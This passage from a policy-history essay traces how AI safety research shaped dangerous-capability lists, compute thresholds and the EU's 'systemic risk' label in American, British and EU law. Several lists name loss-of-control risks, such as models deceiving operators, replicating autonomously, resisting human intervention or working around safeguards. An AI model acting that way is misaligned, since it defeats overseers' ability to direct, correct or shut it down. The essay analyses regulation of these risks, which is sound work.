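| Disinformation (a separate item in the July paper, not in the May one) | Named among social harms in the opening section, but not in the list | Yes: influence operations |

The July paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, matches the order more closely than the May paper does. Apart from disinformation, its examples of dangerous capabilities are the same three as the order's, in the same sequence. The July paper and the order both mention non-experts, while the May paper's entry on weapons does not. The two papers are not independent sources, however, because Leung, Markus Anderljung and Divya Siddarth helped write both.

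The order does not explain why disinformation is missing. The drafters may have seen it as a social harm, since the opening section groups it with fraud, discrimination and bias. The omission had limited legal effect because the three capabilities were only examples. A model exceptionally good at disinformation could still have met the definition if it posed a serious risk to security.

Some items on the list are much stronger evidence of its origin than others. Governments agreed a treaty banning chemical weapons in 1993, so a security official listing dangerous uses of any new technology would probably include them. Suppose drafters who knew the AI safety research would list chemical weapons 95% of the time, and drafters who did not would list them 80% of the time. A reader who initially thought a research source was 50% likely would then raise that estimate to only about 54% after finding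 chemical weapons on the list.

Evading human control is different, because arms control deals with people and states that want weapons, not with a technology that deceives its owners. Suppose, to use invented figures, that drafters who knew the research would list it 60% of the time and others 5% of the time. Finding it in the order would then raise the probability that the drafters knew the research from 50% to about 92%. But 5% may be too low, because newspapers had been reporting warnings about AI and extinction for five months by October 2023, and a drafter could have picked up the idea without reading any research. If the figure is 30%, the probability rises only to about 67%. The order and the July paper use nearly the same phrase about deception and obfuscation. If the paper's original version contained that phrase, it would be stronger evidence than the general idea.

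The order also treats hidden abilities much as the research does. Its definition includes models that someone could easily modify to become dangerous, and it applies even if the developer has added safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues had advised testers to bring out latent abilities, and warned that tests of a finished product may reveal little about the underlying model. A security agency might have reached the same conclusion by itself, since it would expect an enemy to remove the safeguards.

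For the time being, the order used a compute threshold to determine which general-purpose models counted, but it also set up work on testing. It gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology 270 days to launch an initiative on evaluating harmful capabilities, "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity". The examples left out evading human control, which was part of the definition.

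### The British institute's remit

The British government went further and created an organisation to do the testing. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), presented to Parliament in November, set out four areas for early evaluations:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** help with cybercrime, biological or chemical science, persuasion, large-scale disinformation and "weapons acquisition".
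- **Societal impacts:** psychological effects, privacy, bias, discrimination and effects on democracy.
- **System safety and security:** how easily someone can break a model's safeguards.
- **Loss of control:** the ability to deceive operators, replicate autonomously or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

Britain thus kept disinformation, which the American list had dropped. "Weapons acquisition" is also a heading in the May paper's list. Defence ministries usually use the phrase to mean buying weapons for the armed forces, so its use for an AI capability suggests a research source. The remit also covers "abilities and tendencies" that might lead to loss of control, and these terms again correspond to capability and propensity.

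The personal links are closer here than they were for "frontier AI". Bengio, Christiano, Siddarth and Leung, who all advised or joined the taskforce, co-wrote the May paper. The institute made Leung its chief technology officer in May 2024, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*. All four had publicly argued for testing before they took up their roles, which makes them carriers in the sense used in process tracing.

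The government adopted the tests but not the accompanying rules. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended that policymakers require outside audits of highly capable models and make clear in regulation that developers should not deploy models posing extreme risks. The institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and took no responsibility for decisions to release a model. It gave three reasons for government testing: companies' tests followed no common standard, outsiders could not verify the results, and tests related to national security required secret knowledge.

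### Testing in 2025 and 2026

AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes the institute's first milestone as a process for assessing the next generation of advanced systems. In May 2024, the institute published headline results from tests of publicly available models, covering cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems.

AISI now lists its priorities as cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. Its listed work for 2026 includes a May report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee and a study of how fast autonomous cyber capability is advancing. In June, AISI released RealityTest, which checks in five languages whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. RealityTest measures what a model tends to do, so AISI does not test only for capabilities.

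The American institute has a narrower brief. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. All three were national security concerns before AI safety researchers took them up. The examples did not include evading human control, the item on Biden's list most clearly traceable to AI safety research. The centre also compares foreign models with American ones. Its September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek covered performance, cost, security flaws and political censorship.

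Governments do not publish everything they learn. AISI states that it "cannot publish the full scope" of its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive. Shevlane and colleagues had given reasons for such caution: results can show attackers what is possible, someone could train a model on the test questions to make it more dangerous, and anyone can use the techniques for drawing out hidden abilities. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from fully checking the government's tests, and the government had made the same complaint about companies' tests.

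### Capabilities and uses

A list of capabilities describes what a model can do, but not who will use it, for what purpose or on whom. Critics of the Bletchley summit worried about AI in policing and job interviews, where a system can do harm without any of the nine capabilities. Some systems do harm because they work badly, like the medical algorithms mentioned in the British discussion paper that misdiagnosed patients. Testing for dangerous capabilities would not have found that fault. The government's science office wrote in its annex that a model's risks also depend on "the context in which it is deployed".

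Shevlane and colleagues had already answered much of this. They wanted governments to assess both the setting and the model, and noted that the draft EU law already dealt with high-risk uses. They argued for testing the model as well because one with sufficiently dangerous capabilities can be risky even in a harmless-looking setting, as when a homework assistant can explain how to make a pathogen. They left out incompetent systems because existing accuracy tests suited those better, and risks that depend mainly on society because testing a model reveals less about them. They called model evaluation necessary but not sufficient.

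This answers the charge that the concept ignores how people use AI well enough, but it is a less convincing answer to the complaint about attention, because an institute with limited staff has to choose what to test. In 2023, one of the British institute's four areas of evaluation included bias and discrimination. Its current statement of priorities does not name them, although it still studies how AI influences people. The division of labour that Shevlane and colleagues proposed works only if some other body is examining those harms.

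## How did an amount of training compute become a legal threshold?

Testers cannot check a model for dangerous capabilities until it exists, so a developer planning a new model cannot use such tests to find out whether a law will apply to it. Biden's executive order, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 avoid this problem by using the number of calculations needed to train a model as a proxy for its capability and, less directly, its danger.

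### Why lawmakers count operations

In *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), written while he was working at GovAI, Lennart Heim argued that exceeding a threshold should lead to closer examination of a model but should not by itself decide how the law treats it.

Compute works well as a legal threshold because companies know roughly how much a large training run will use before it starts. They have to pay for the chips, so they plan these runs carefully. A cloud provider can also check roughly how much computing a customer has used without seeing the model's design or data. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods generally gets a weaker model.

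Training compute is linked to capability by scaling laws, which describe how a model's average prediction error falls smoothly as developers increase compute together with data and parameters. Particular abilities, however, can appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions could hardly do arithmetic before performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations. Regulators can therefore use a threshold to pick out models that are likely to be capable in general, but not to determine which dangerous abilities those models have.

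For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It takes part in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the size of the largest Llama model that Meta released in 2024, therefore needs

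6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but a little over a third of the 10²⁶ in Biden's order and in SB 53. A developer would have to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶.

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost of reaching each threshold. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and added 50% for bugs and failed runs. On those assumptions, reaching 10²⁵ costs about $10 million and reaching 10²⁶ about $104 million. The 405-billion-parameter model would cost about $38 million.

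### From records of compute to proposals

Setting a sensible threshold requires knowing how much compute existing models have used. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected estimates for 123 notable systems, the oldest from 1952. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months after that. From late 2015, companies also trained a separate group of much larger models, beginning with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. Training compute for this group doubled roughly every ten months, and by early 2022 the largest models had used about 10²⁴ operations. Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be right to within a factor of two, which is precise enough for thresholds that differ by a factor of ten.

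On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested using compute as a legal trigger in testimony to a U.S. Senate subcommittee (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). Senator Jon Ossoff asked what a law on AI should cover, and Altman replied that the "easiest" method would be to set an amount of compute, which might have to fall as developers found more efficient algorithms. He would have preferred to name capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents, but thought this would be harder.

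Six days later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues proposed an international authority that would inspect any project above "a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold". Neither the proposal nor Altman's Senate testimony included a number for the threshold.

In an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper of July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that a regulator could assume that any foundation model might have dangerous capabilities if it was trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example, 10²⁶ FLOP". They made no "definite recommendation". They chose the figure because it was probably more than anyone had used to train a model, and because the computing alone would cost about $100 million or more. They also suggested exempting every model below 10²⁶ FLOP, so that academics and small developers would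 know the rules did not apply to them.

They foresaw that better algorithms would get more out of the same compute, so increasingly capable models would fall below a fixed threshold. One remedy was to lower the threshold by a formula, much as American law adjusts some sums of money for inflation. Someone might also take an openly released model from just below the threshold and train it further, so they suggested light requirements on the open release of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount.

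These passages are in the revision published after Biden's order. If the July version did not contain the 10²⁶ threshold, Anderljung and colleagues could have taken it from the order. But that is less likely because their reasons for choosing it don't depend on the order.

### 10²⁶ in Washington and 10²⁵ in Brussels

Biden's order also set a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic codes of viruses. This is a thousand times lower than the order's general threshold of 10²⁶, presumably because a specialised biological model can be dangerous at a much smaller size than a general one. The biological threshold probably did not come from *Frontier AI Regulation*, which left narrow models out of its definition of frontier AI.

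The main threshold placed very little burden on companies at first. In April 2024, Heim knew of no public model above 10²⁶ and of only one that appeared to exceed the biological threshold. This supports the view that practical interests explain the choice. A White House that wanted to act on AI without burdening any existing product would have found 10²⁶ attractive, regardless of what research its staff had read.

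Compute entered the EU's debate late, according to Cornelia Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an article on the political deal of December 2023. The negotiators discussed a wider range of figures, from 10²¹ to 10²⁶, and settled on 10²⁵. Companies had been training models above the lowest of these figures since 2015, according to data that Sevilla and colleagues collected. Even the figure they chose covered some systems already in use, the Associated Press reported in September 2024 in *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, which ABC News carried. Clark predicted that the EU would end up regulating more companies than it expected, and guessed that the French developer Mistral had already spent enough on one model to cross the threshold.

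A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP falls into the EU's strictest category for general-purpose models unless its provider can show that it doesn't belong there. The EU also counts more compute than most estimates, which include only the final main training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* quotes a passage in the Act that adds compute used to improve the model before release, such as for fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The formula above can therefore underestimate the total for EU purposes.

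### American state laws

California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It had a separate threshold for people who modified someone else's model, under which fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have produced a new covered model. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

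A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It drops the $100 million test and counts the compute used for later fine-tuning. Newsom accepted the same compute threshold in a law that required less of developers, so his objection to the threshold was evidently not decisive on its own. SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

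New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a cost test of $100 million. Amendments agreed with Governor Hochul then brought it closer to California's law. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reported that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks once the act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also targets "large frontier developers" and will require them to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

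A revenue test protects small companies more reliably than a compute threshold does, though it measures danger no better. As chips become cheaper, a small company may be able to afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and under a compute threshold alone it would face the same duties as the largest developers.

| Text | Threshold, in total operations | Effect of exceeding it | Status in December 2026 |
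|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation* | 10²⁶, as an example | None, as it was only a proposal | Not applicable |
| Biden's order | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties | In force |
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ and a cost above $100 million | Safety duties | Vetoed in September 2024 |
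| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | Transparency duties, heavier for developers with large revenues | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | 10²⁶ and a cost above $100 million | Safety duties | Amended; takes effect in January 2027 |

### Who proposed it?

Kutterer wrote that the "Center for AI Governance", presumably GovAI, had introduced the suggestion to regulate capable models by measuring compute. The footnote cites *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which recommends no threshold, reporting duty or other rule. Sevilla and colleagues did write that their subject mattered to policymakers and that the trend showed "the strategic importance of hardware infrastructure and engineers". It was also not really a GovAI paper, since Heim was the only one of the six authors who listed GovAI as an affiliation, though the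 acknowledgements thank several people connected with it, including Markus Anderljung.

Kutterer may still be right about who made the suggestion. Anderljung was a main contributor to *Frontier AI Regulation*, which does propose a compute threshold and which Kutterer cites in the next footnote. Heim wrote in April 2024 that his views drew on a year of discussions with governments and others, and mentioned shared memos. Unpublished memos to EU negotiators could have contained the proposal. But the citation does not show that this happened, and Altman had publicly made the same suggestion before the white paper came out. Someone who relied on the footnote would date the proposal to February 2022, which these documents suggest is more than a year too early.

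The number 10²⁶ is poor evidence of where the threshold came from, because people who set thresholds nearly always choose powers of ten. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. The four that limit total training compute use 10²², 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁷. There are only six whole powers of ten from 10²¹ to 10²⁶, and a drafter in late 2023 who wanted the lowest one above every existing model would probably have chosen 10²⁶ independently.

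In an invented example, drafters who had read *Frontier AI Regulation* have a 90% chance of choosing 10²⁶ as the threshold, and other drafters have a 60% chance. If someone initially thought it 50% likely that the drafters had read the paper, learning that they chose 10²⁶ would raise that only to 60%. The EU chose a different number, so the paper might have supplied the method there but not the figure.

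Wording is better evidence of how the threshold passed from one document to another. Biden's order, SB 1047 and SB 53 all contain the phrase "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". Developers train AI models mainly with floating-point arithmetic, so someone writing a definition from scratch could easily have left out integers. The shared phrase makes it very likely that California's drafters worked from the order or from a text that had copied it. It does not connect the order to the researchers, who wrote "FLOP".

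### Operations and operations per second

The American and EU thresholds are both totals of the operations used in training, however long it takes, but the Associated Press described both as speeds. It reported the American threshold as 10²⁶ floating-point operations "per second", or 100 septillion calculations each second.

The error is large, because a threshold of 10²⁶ operations per second would cover nobody. Clark assumed that an H100 chip performs about 8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. At that rate, a company would need about 125 billion chips to reach the threshold, and could then train the 405-billion-parameter model in roughly a third of a second.

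Kutterer made the same mistake in a footnote, which defines FLOPs as "Floating-Point Operations Per Second" and calls them a measure of processing speed. But the main text correctly describes the calculation as the speed of the computers multiplied by the number of seconds they ran.

The confusion between total operations and speed is understandable, partly because "computing power", the phrase in Biden's order, often means speed. The order also had a separate reporting rule that was based on speed. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), that rule applied to computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with fast enough networking. Heim recommended that the EU write "operations" or "FLOP" instead of "FLOPs", and the final Act spells out "floating point operations".

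These mistakes affected descriptions of the law, not the law itself. What the number was supposed to indicate also changed. Anderljung and colleagues offered 10²⁶ as a sign that a model might be dangerous. In the EU, 10²⁵ is a sign of "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Kutterer pointed out that it was unclear whether the two ideas were the same, or how the lower number related to the higher one. A model can be among the most advanced of its time without being able to cause a catastrophe, so passing the EU threshold implies less about danger. Because the threshold is lower, it also covers more models.

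### The case against thresholds

In October 2023, during the EU's talks, Google sent negotiators a paper called *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, has published it. Google accepted that larger models were generally more capable "as of now", but only if the design, training method and data stayed the same. It argued that developers kept changing all of these in practice and that small models such as Mistral 7B performed surprisingly well, so a threshold would miss unsafe models that used little compute.

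Google also imagined two models trained with the same amount of compute. One developer checks its data and tests its model continuously, and the other does neither, so the second model is less safe. Google wanted the EU to judge models by their performance in tests, as regulators judge cars by crash tests.

Under the AI Act, the threshold helps determine who has to test, so if both models exceed it, the careless developer must do the testing that the careful one has already done. This example would be a good objection to a law that instead treated compute as a safety rating. The comparison with cars also leaves out a practical difference. A carmaker knows before building a car that it will face a crash test, whereas an AI developer could not be sure before training that its model would score highly enough for the rules to apply.

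Google acknowledged that suitable tests were "not commonly established or defined", and wanted the details worked out in voluntary codes. If negotiators had agreed, the law would have had no usable dividing line for some time, which would have suited Google. But Google's motives do not affect whether its point about small models is right.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the nonprofit research division of the AI company Cohere, took that point further in a July 2024 paper. In passages quoted by ABC News, she found "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk and called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes her argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Risk also depends on what developers do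 with a model after training.

A fixed compute threshold can quickly become outdated as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that rate had continued from October 2023 to October 2026, developers could have used one-sixteenth of the compute, or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, to match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁶ operations. The newer model would fall below even the EU's threshold.

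Developers can also shift computation from training to use. A model may answer better if it reasons for longer, or if it produces many answers and picks the best. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that does more work on each question. Neither the EU's threshold nor the one in Biden's order counted computation during use. Ansari lists three other ways to stay below a threshold, taken from Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, and expanding a model that is already trained. The EU's broad method of counting may make some of these harder.

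Other critics thought the thresholds would restrict the wrong things. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took 10²⁶ operations. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, thought the measure had emerged in "good faith" but was already becoming obsolete. Jernite was more concerned about widely used models, which can affect society greatly without being especially large.

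The defenders mostly conceded that compute was an imperfect measure. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored SB 1047, wrote that 10²⁶ was a clear way to exclude models that existing tests had shown to be incapable of critical harm. Anthony Aguirre, director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the bill, accepted that thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but he thought this was a poor argument for governments to do nothing. Heim answered Jernite's concern by saying that other laws, aimed at particular uses of AI, should deal with most effects on society.

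These replies justify using a threshold as a first filter for finding the largest new models, provided that regulators can also reach models below it. The EU's Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as test results or the number of users. The replies are much weaker for a law without such an alternative, since an efficient and dangerous model could escape it.

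### Thresholds in late 2026

The 10²⁶ threshold was aimed at future models when Biden signed his order, but the largest models have since passed it. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a rough estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the biggest training runs of 2026. That is about 300 times the largest figure Sevilla and colleagues recorded in early 2022, which implies a doubling roughly every six months.

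Because of this growth, more and more large models exceed a fixed threshold, including some that are no longer near the frontier. This is the opposite of the problem Hooker described, in which efficient models fall below it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues, who broadly support the EU's approach, recommended raising its threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly. The Act has no formula for updating the threshold, which was still 10²⁵ when Ansari wrote in September 2026.

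In the United States, the federal reporting duty ended when Biden's order did. President Trump's June 2026 order encourages companies to give the government 30 days' access to "covered frontier models" before release. It explicitly rules out licensing or any requirement for advance approval, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). California's SB 53 still uses the figure from Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations, as part of a binding definition.

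## Where did the EU's "systemic risk" come from?

A model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is normally classed in law as a general-purpose AI model "with systemic risk". EU policymakers knew the term before they applied it to AI models. Financial regulators were using it after the 2008 crisis, and the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks. EU lawmakers may simply have reused the term. They may also have wanted a legal name for the severe risks from frontier models that safety researchers had been describing since spring 2023. The term's origin matters because platform law deals mostly with issues such as illegal content and elections, while the researchers worried about weapons and loss of control.

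### Banks and platforms

In October 2009, three international financial bodies, the IMF, BIS and FSB, advised G20 governments on how to identify systemically important banks and markets. Their *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* defined systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that results from damage to the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy. An event must meet both conditions to count as systemic. If share prices collapse and people spend less because they are poorer, the economy may suffer badly, but the event isn't systemic as long as banks keep lending and payments go through. It becomes systemic if the losses force banks to cut credit.

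The guidance gave three criteria for an institution's importance: its size, how easily others could replace its services, and how closely it is linked to the rest of the system. Small institutions can matter as a group if they tend to get into trouble at the same time. The guidance also warned against dividing institutions sharply into systemic and non-systemic, because importance comes in degrees and changes with the state of the economy.

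The EU brought the concept of systemic risk into its law with *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010*, which created a board to watch for such risks. In *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, Palumbo (2026) identifies finance as the first area where EU legislators used the concept.

The Digital Services Act extended the term beyond finance. Its heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of the population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). Article 34 of the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), requires these companies to assess at least once a year the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. The Act doesn't define the term, but it lists risks that every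 assessment must include, among them illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children.

Regulators have read the list broadly. Their first overview of such risks includes child sexual abuse material and dangerous or counterfeit cosmetics and toys, according to a summary by Poland's communications regulator, UKE, *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025). A counterfeit toy can hurt a child, but it doesn't set off other failures as a collapsing bank does, so "systemic" here often means little more than "on a very large scale".

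Palumbo argues for a more demanding meaning, in which systemic risks include risks *to* a social system, such as public debate, as well as risks *from* a large technical one. This would bring the term closer to its financial sense. But bank supervisors can at least look up who owes money to whom, while Palumbo accepts that nobody has a unified theory of how social systems fail.

### The definition in the AI Act

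The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the AI Act's definitions, sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
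- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", the chain of companies and products that build on a model.

The Act counts capabilities as high-impact if they "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models of this kind.

The AI Act's wording suggests both origins. The Digital Services Act refers to "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, and the AI Act refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on a list of interests that includes them. This similarity is only modest evidence by itself, since "reasonably foreseeable" is also common in product safety law. But the AI Act's description of high-impact capabilities is very close to the British government's second definition of frontier AI. Both use the phrase "match or exceed the capabilities" and make the comparison with the most advanced models.

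artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* gives examples of systemic risks. A recital explains the purpose of a law's articles but creates no duties itself. This one combines the concerns of platform regulators with those of safety researchers, and credits many of its examples to unnamed "international approaches".

| Example in the recital | In the Digital Services Act? | In the 2023 research on dangerous capabilities? |
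|---|---|---|
| Illegal or discriminatory content | Yes | No |
| Harm to privacy | Yes | No |
| Disinformation and threats to democracy | Yes | Yes, as disinformation, persuasion and political strategy |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No, though illegal sales of dangerous chemicals count | Yes |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | No | Yes |
| Loss of control linked to "alignment with human intent" | No | Yes |
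| Models that copy themselves or train other models | No | Yes |
| A "chain reaction" that affects a whole city or community | No | No; it most resembles the financial meaning |

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, contrasts this with finance, where systemic risk means failures that start inside the system and spread through its connections. According to Carey, AI risks also come from a model's contact with the society around it. This contrast is a little too sharp, because the 2009 guidance also covered shocks that start outside the financial system. The two differ more clearly in what a failure damages, since financial regulators protect one system with fairly well-known connections, whereas the AI Act protects "society as a whole".

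### A small model that spreads disinformation

Suppose a developer releases a small general-purpose model trained with 10²³ operations. Campaigners in several countries use it to write false stories about an election that reach tens of millions of people. The three bodies of law treat this case differently from one another, and the same is true of the opposite case, a very powerful model with hardly any users.

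| Case | Finance | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, disinformation that reaches millions | No | Yes, for a very large platform that carries the stories | Not automatically, but the Commission might designate the model |
| Frontier model with fifty users | No | No | Yes |

In finance, the stories would count only if they disrupted financial services, for example by convincing people that their banks were about to fail and so causing a run.

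Under the Digital Services Act, a very large platform would have to assess the stories' effect on the election, whatever produced them. The model's developer would have no such duty, because a model isn't a platform. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes a study of Russian disinformation that the Commission published in 2023. The study weighed the severity of content against its reach, so the more harmful the content was, the smaller the audience it needed to pose a systemic risk. By that measure, false election stories with tens of millions of readers would probably pose one.

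The AI Act's definition leads to the opposite conclusion. The small model has shown that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, so the risk fails the first condition. Kutterer raises this problem and finds that most of the risks OpenAI had listed for GPT-4 had already appeared in smaller predecessors. The new risk came from connecting GPT-4 to other systems, which let it find risky alternatives to things its safeguards blocked. A strict reading of "specific to" would therefore exclude most known risks, including the disinformation that the recital names.

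The Commission can also add a model to the class under Article 51 if it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of the most advanced models. Recital 111 adds that a model should count if it has "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Kutterer reports that the negotiators' text presumed such an impact once a model had 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A small model built into many companies' products could pass that threshold, while one that campaigners download and run privately might have no registered users. If the Commission designated the model built into products, its provider would have to assess systemic risks that don't fit the Act's definition well.

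Palumbo points out that under the AI Act, a provider with few customers can create systemic risks, which is impossible for a platform under the Digital Services Act. This difference makes sense if the fear is that one user might build a weapon or that the model might escape control, since neither requires a large audience.

### Is the definition circular?

Kutterer complained of "tautologically structured definitions". Under the Act, a model presents systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and a systemic risk is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission can classify a model as presenting systemic risk without identifying any harm it might do. Kutterer expected inconsistent interpretations and more challenges from providers.

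The chain of definitions ends with high-impact capabilities, which are defined by comparison with the most advanced models. Testers can make that comparison without knowing anything about risk. A provider with a model in the class must then evaluate it and assess and reduce its risks, so the class works as a list of models to inspect. Recital 111 states the underlying assumption that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", a factual claim that could turn out to be false. The procedure for leaving the class also fits this reading. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider above the compute threshold can contest the classification with evidence about its model's capabilities.

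This defence justifies the logic better than the name. "With systemic risk" sounds like the result of an inspection, but the law applies the label before any inspection. The law also compares models with the most advanced ones, so the standard rises as technology improves. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after better models appear, but its capabilities may no longer match the most advanced ones, which would give its provider an argument for removing it from the class.

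Carey has a different objection, which the defence doesn't answer. Carey thinks lawmakers used "systemic risk" as a stand-in for their uncertainty about what these models might do, and so left companies to decide much of what it means. Carey also criticises the Act for sorting models into those with systemic risk and those without, which the 2009 financial guidance had advised against doing with banks. But a legal duty needs a dividing line somewhere, and the guidance was only meant to inform supervisors' judgement.

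### The change of label in December 2023

For most of the autumn of 2023, negotiators named the top class of models after their capabilities, at first calling them "very capable" foundation models. Mangin reported in *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* that by November the Spanish government, which was chairing the member states' talks, was proposing stricter rules for "high-impact" models. France and Germany were among the states that objected. They wanted the law to regulate AI systems according to their level of risk, not the models underlying them.

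The old label was still in use on 1 December, when Stanford CRFM, a university centre for research on foundation models, published a proposed compromise with a "high-impact tier". Under the proposal, the threshold would depend on "demonstrated societal/systemic impact", possibly measured by the number of customers, users or queries. That would have made reach the main criterion, as it is in the Digital Services Act.

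Negotiators chose a different test. On 7 December, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report by the news site Euractiv that a compromise text would automatically categorise models above 10²⁵ operations as "systemic". The negotiators reached their deal the next day.

"High-impact" remained as the test for the new "systemic risk" label, so the class was now named for danger but still defined by capability. In September, by contrast, the British government had kept the name "frontier AI" and removed danger from its definition.

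People soon used the new label in its everyday sense. Two days after the deal, the law professor Philipp Hacker argued in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) for a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, which would take in "large models that already demonstrate systemic risks", such as GPT-3.5. He worried that even smaller models might help with malicious software and biochemical terrorism. Under the Act's definition, however, systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a model well behind them can't present it.

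It is less clear why the negotiators changed the label. Kutterer thought that the pressure to finish quickly, the vigorous debate about existential risk, and the resemblance to the risks in the Digital Services Act had "likely played a role". Judging from the order of events, the negotiators may also have been responding to the Franco-German objection, since a class named after a risk was easier to defend in a law that was supposed to be based on risk. Kutterer did defend it in those terms, as an extra risk category that was not tied to a single use. But the Commission had guided the agreement with a proposal that Kutterer described as "not publicly available", so the label may have circulated among officials for some time before the press reported it.

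### The Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. The final version appeared in July 2025. Palumbo notes that its chapter on safety and security identifies systemic risks that the Act's definition does not list. It singles out four:

- **Weapons:** help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
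- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** help with sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Companies that sign the chapter must assess all four. They must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The Code gives only examples of these other risks, including risks to critical infrastructure, privacy, the environment and democratic processes.

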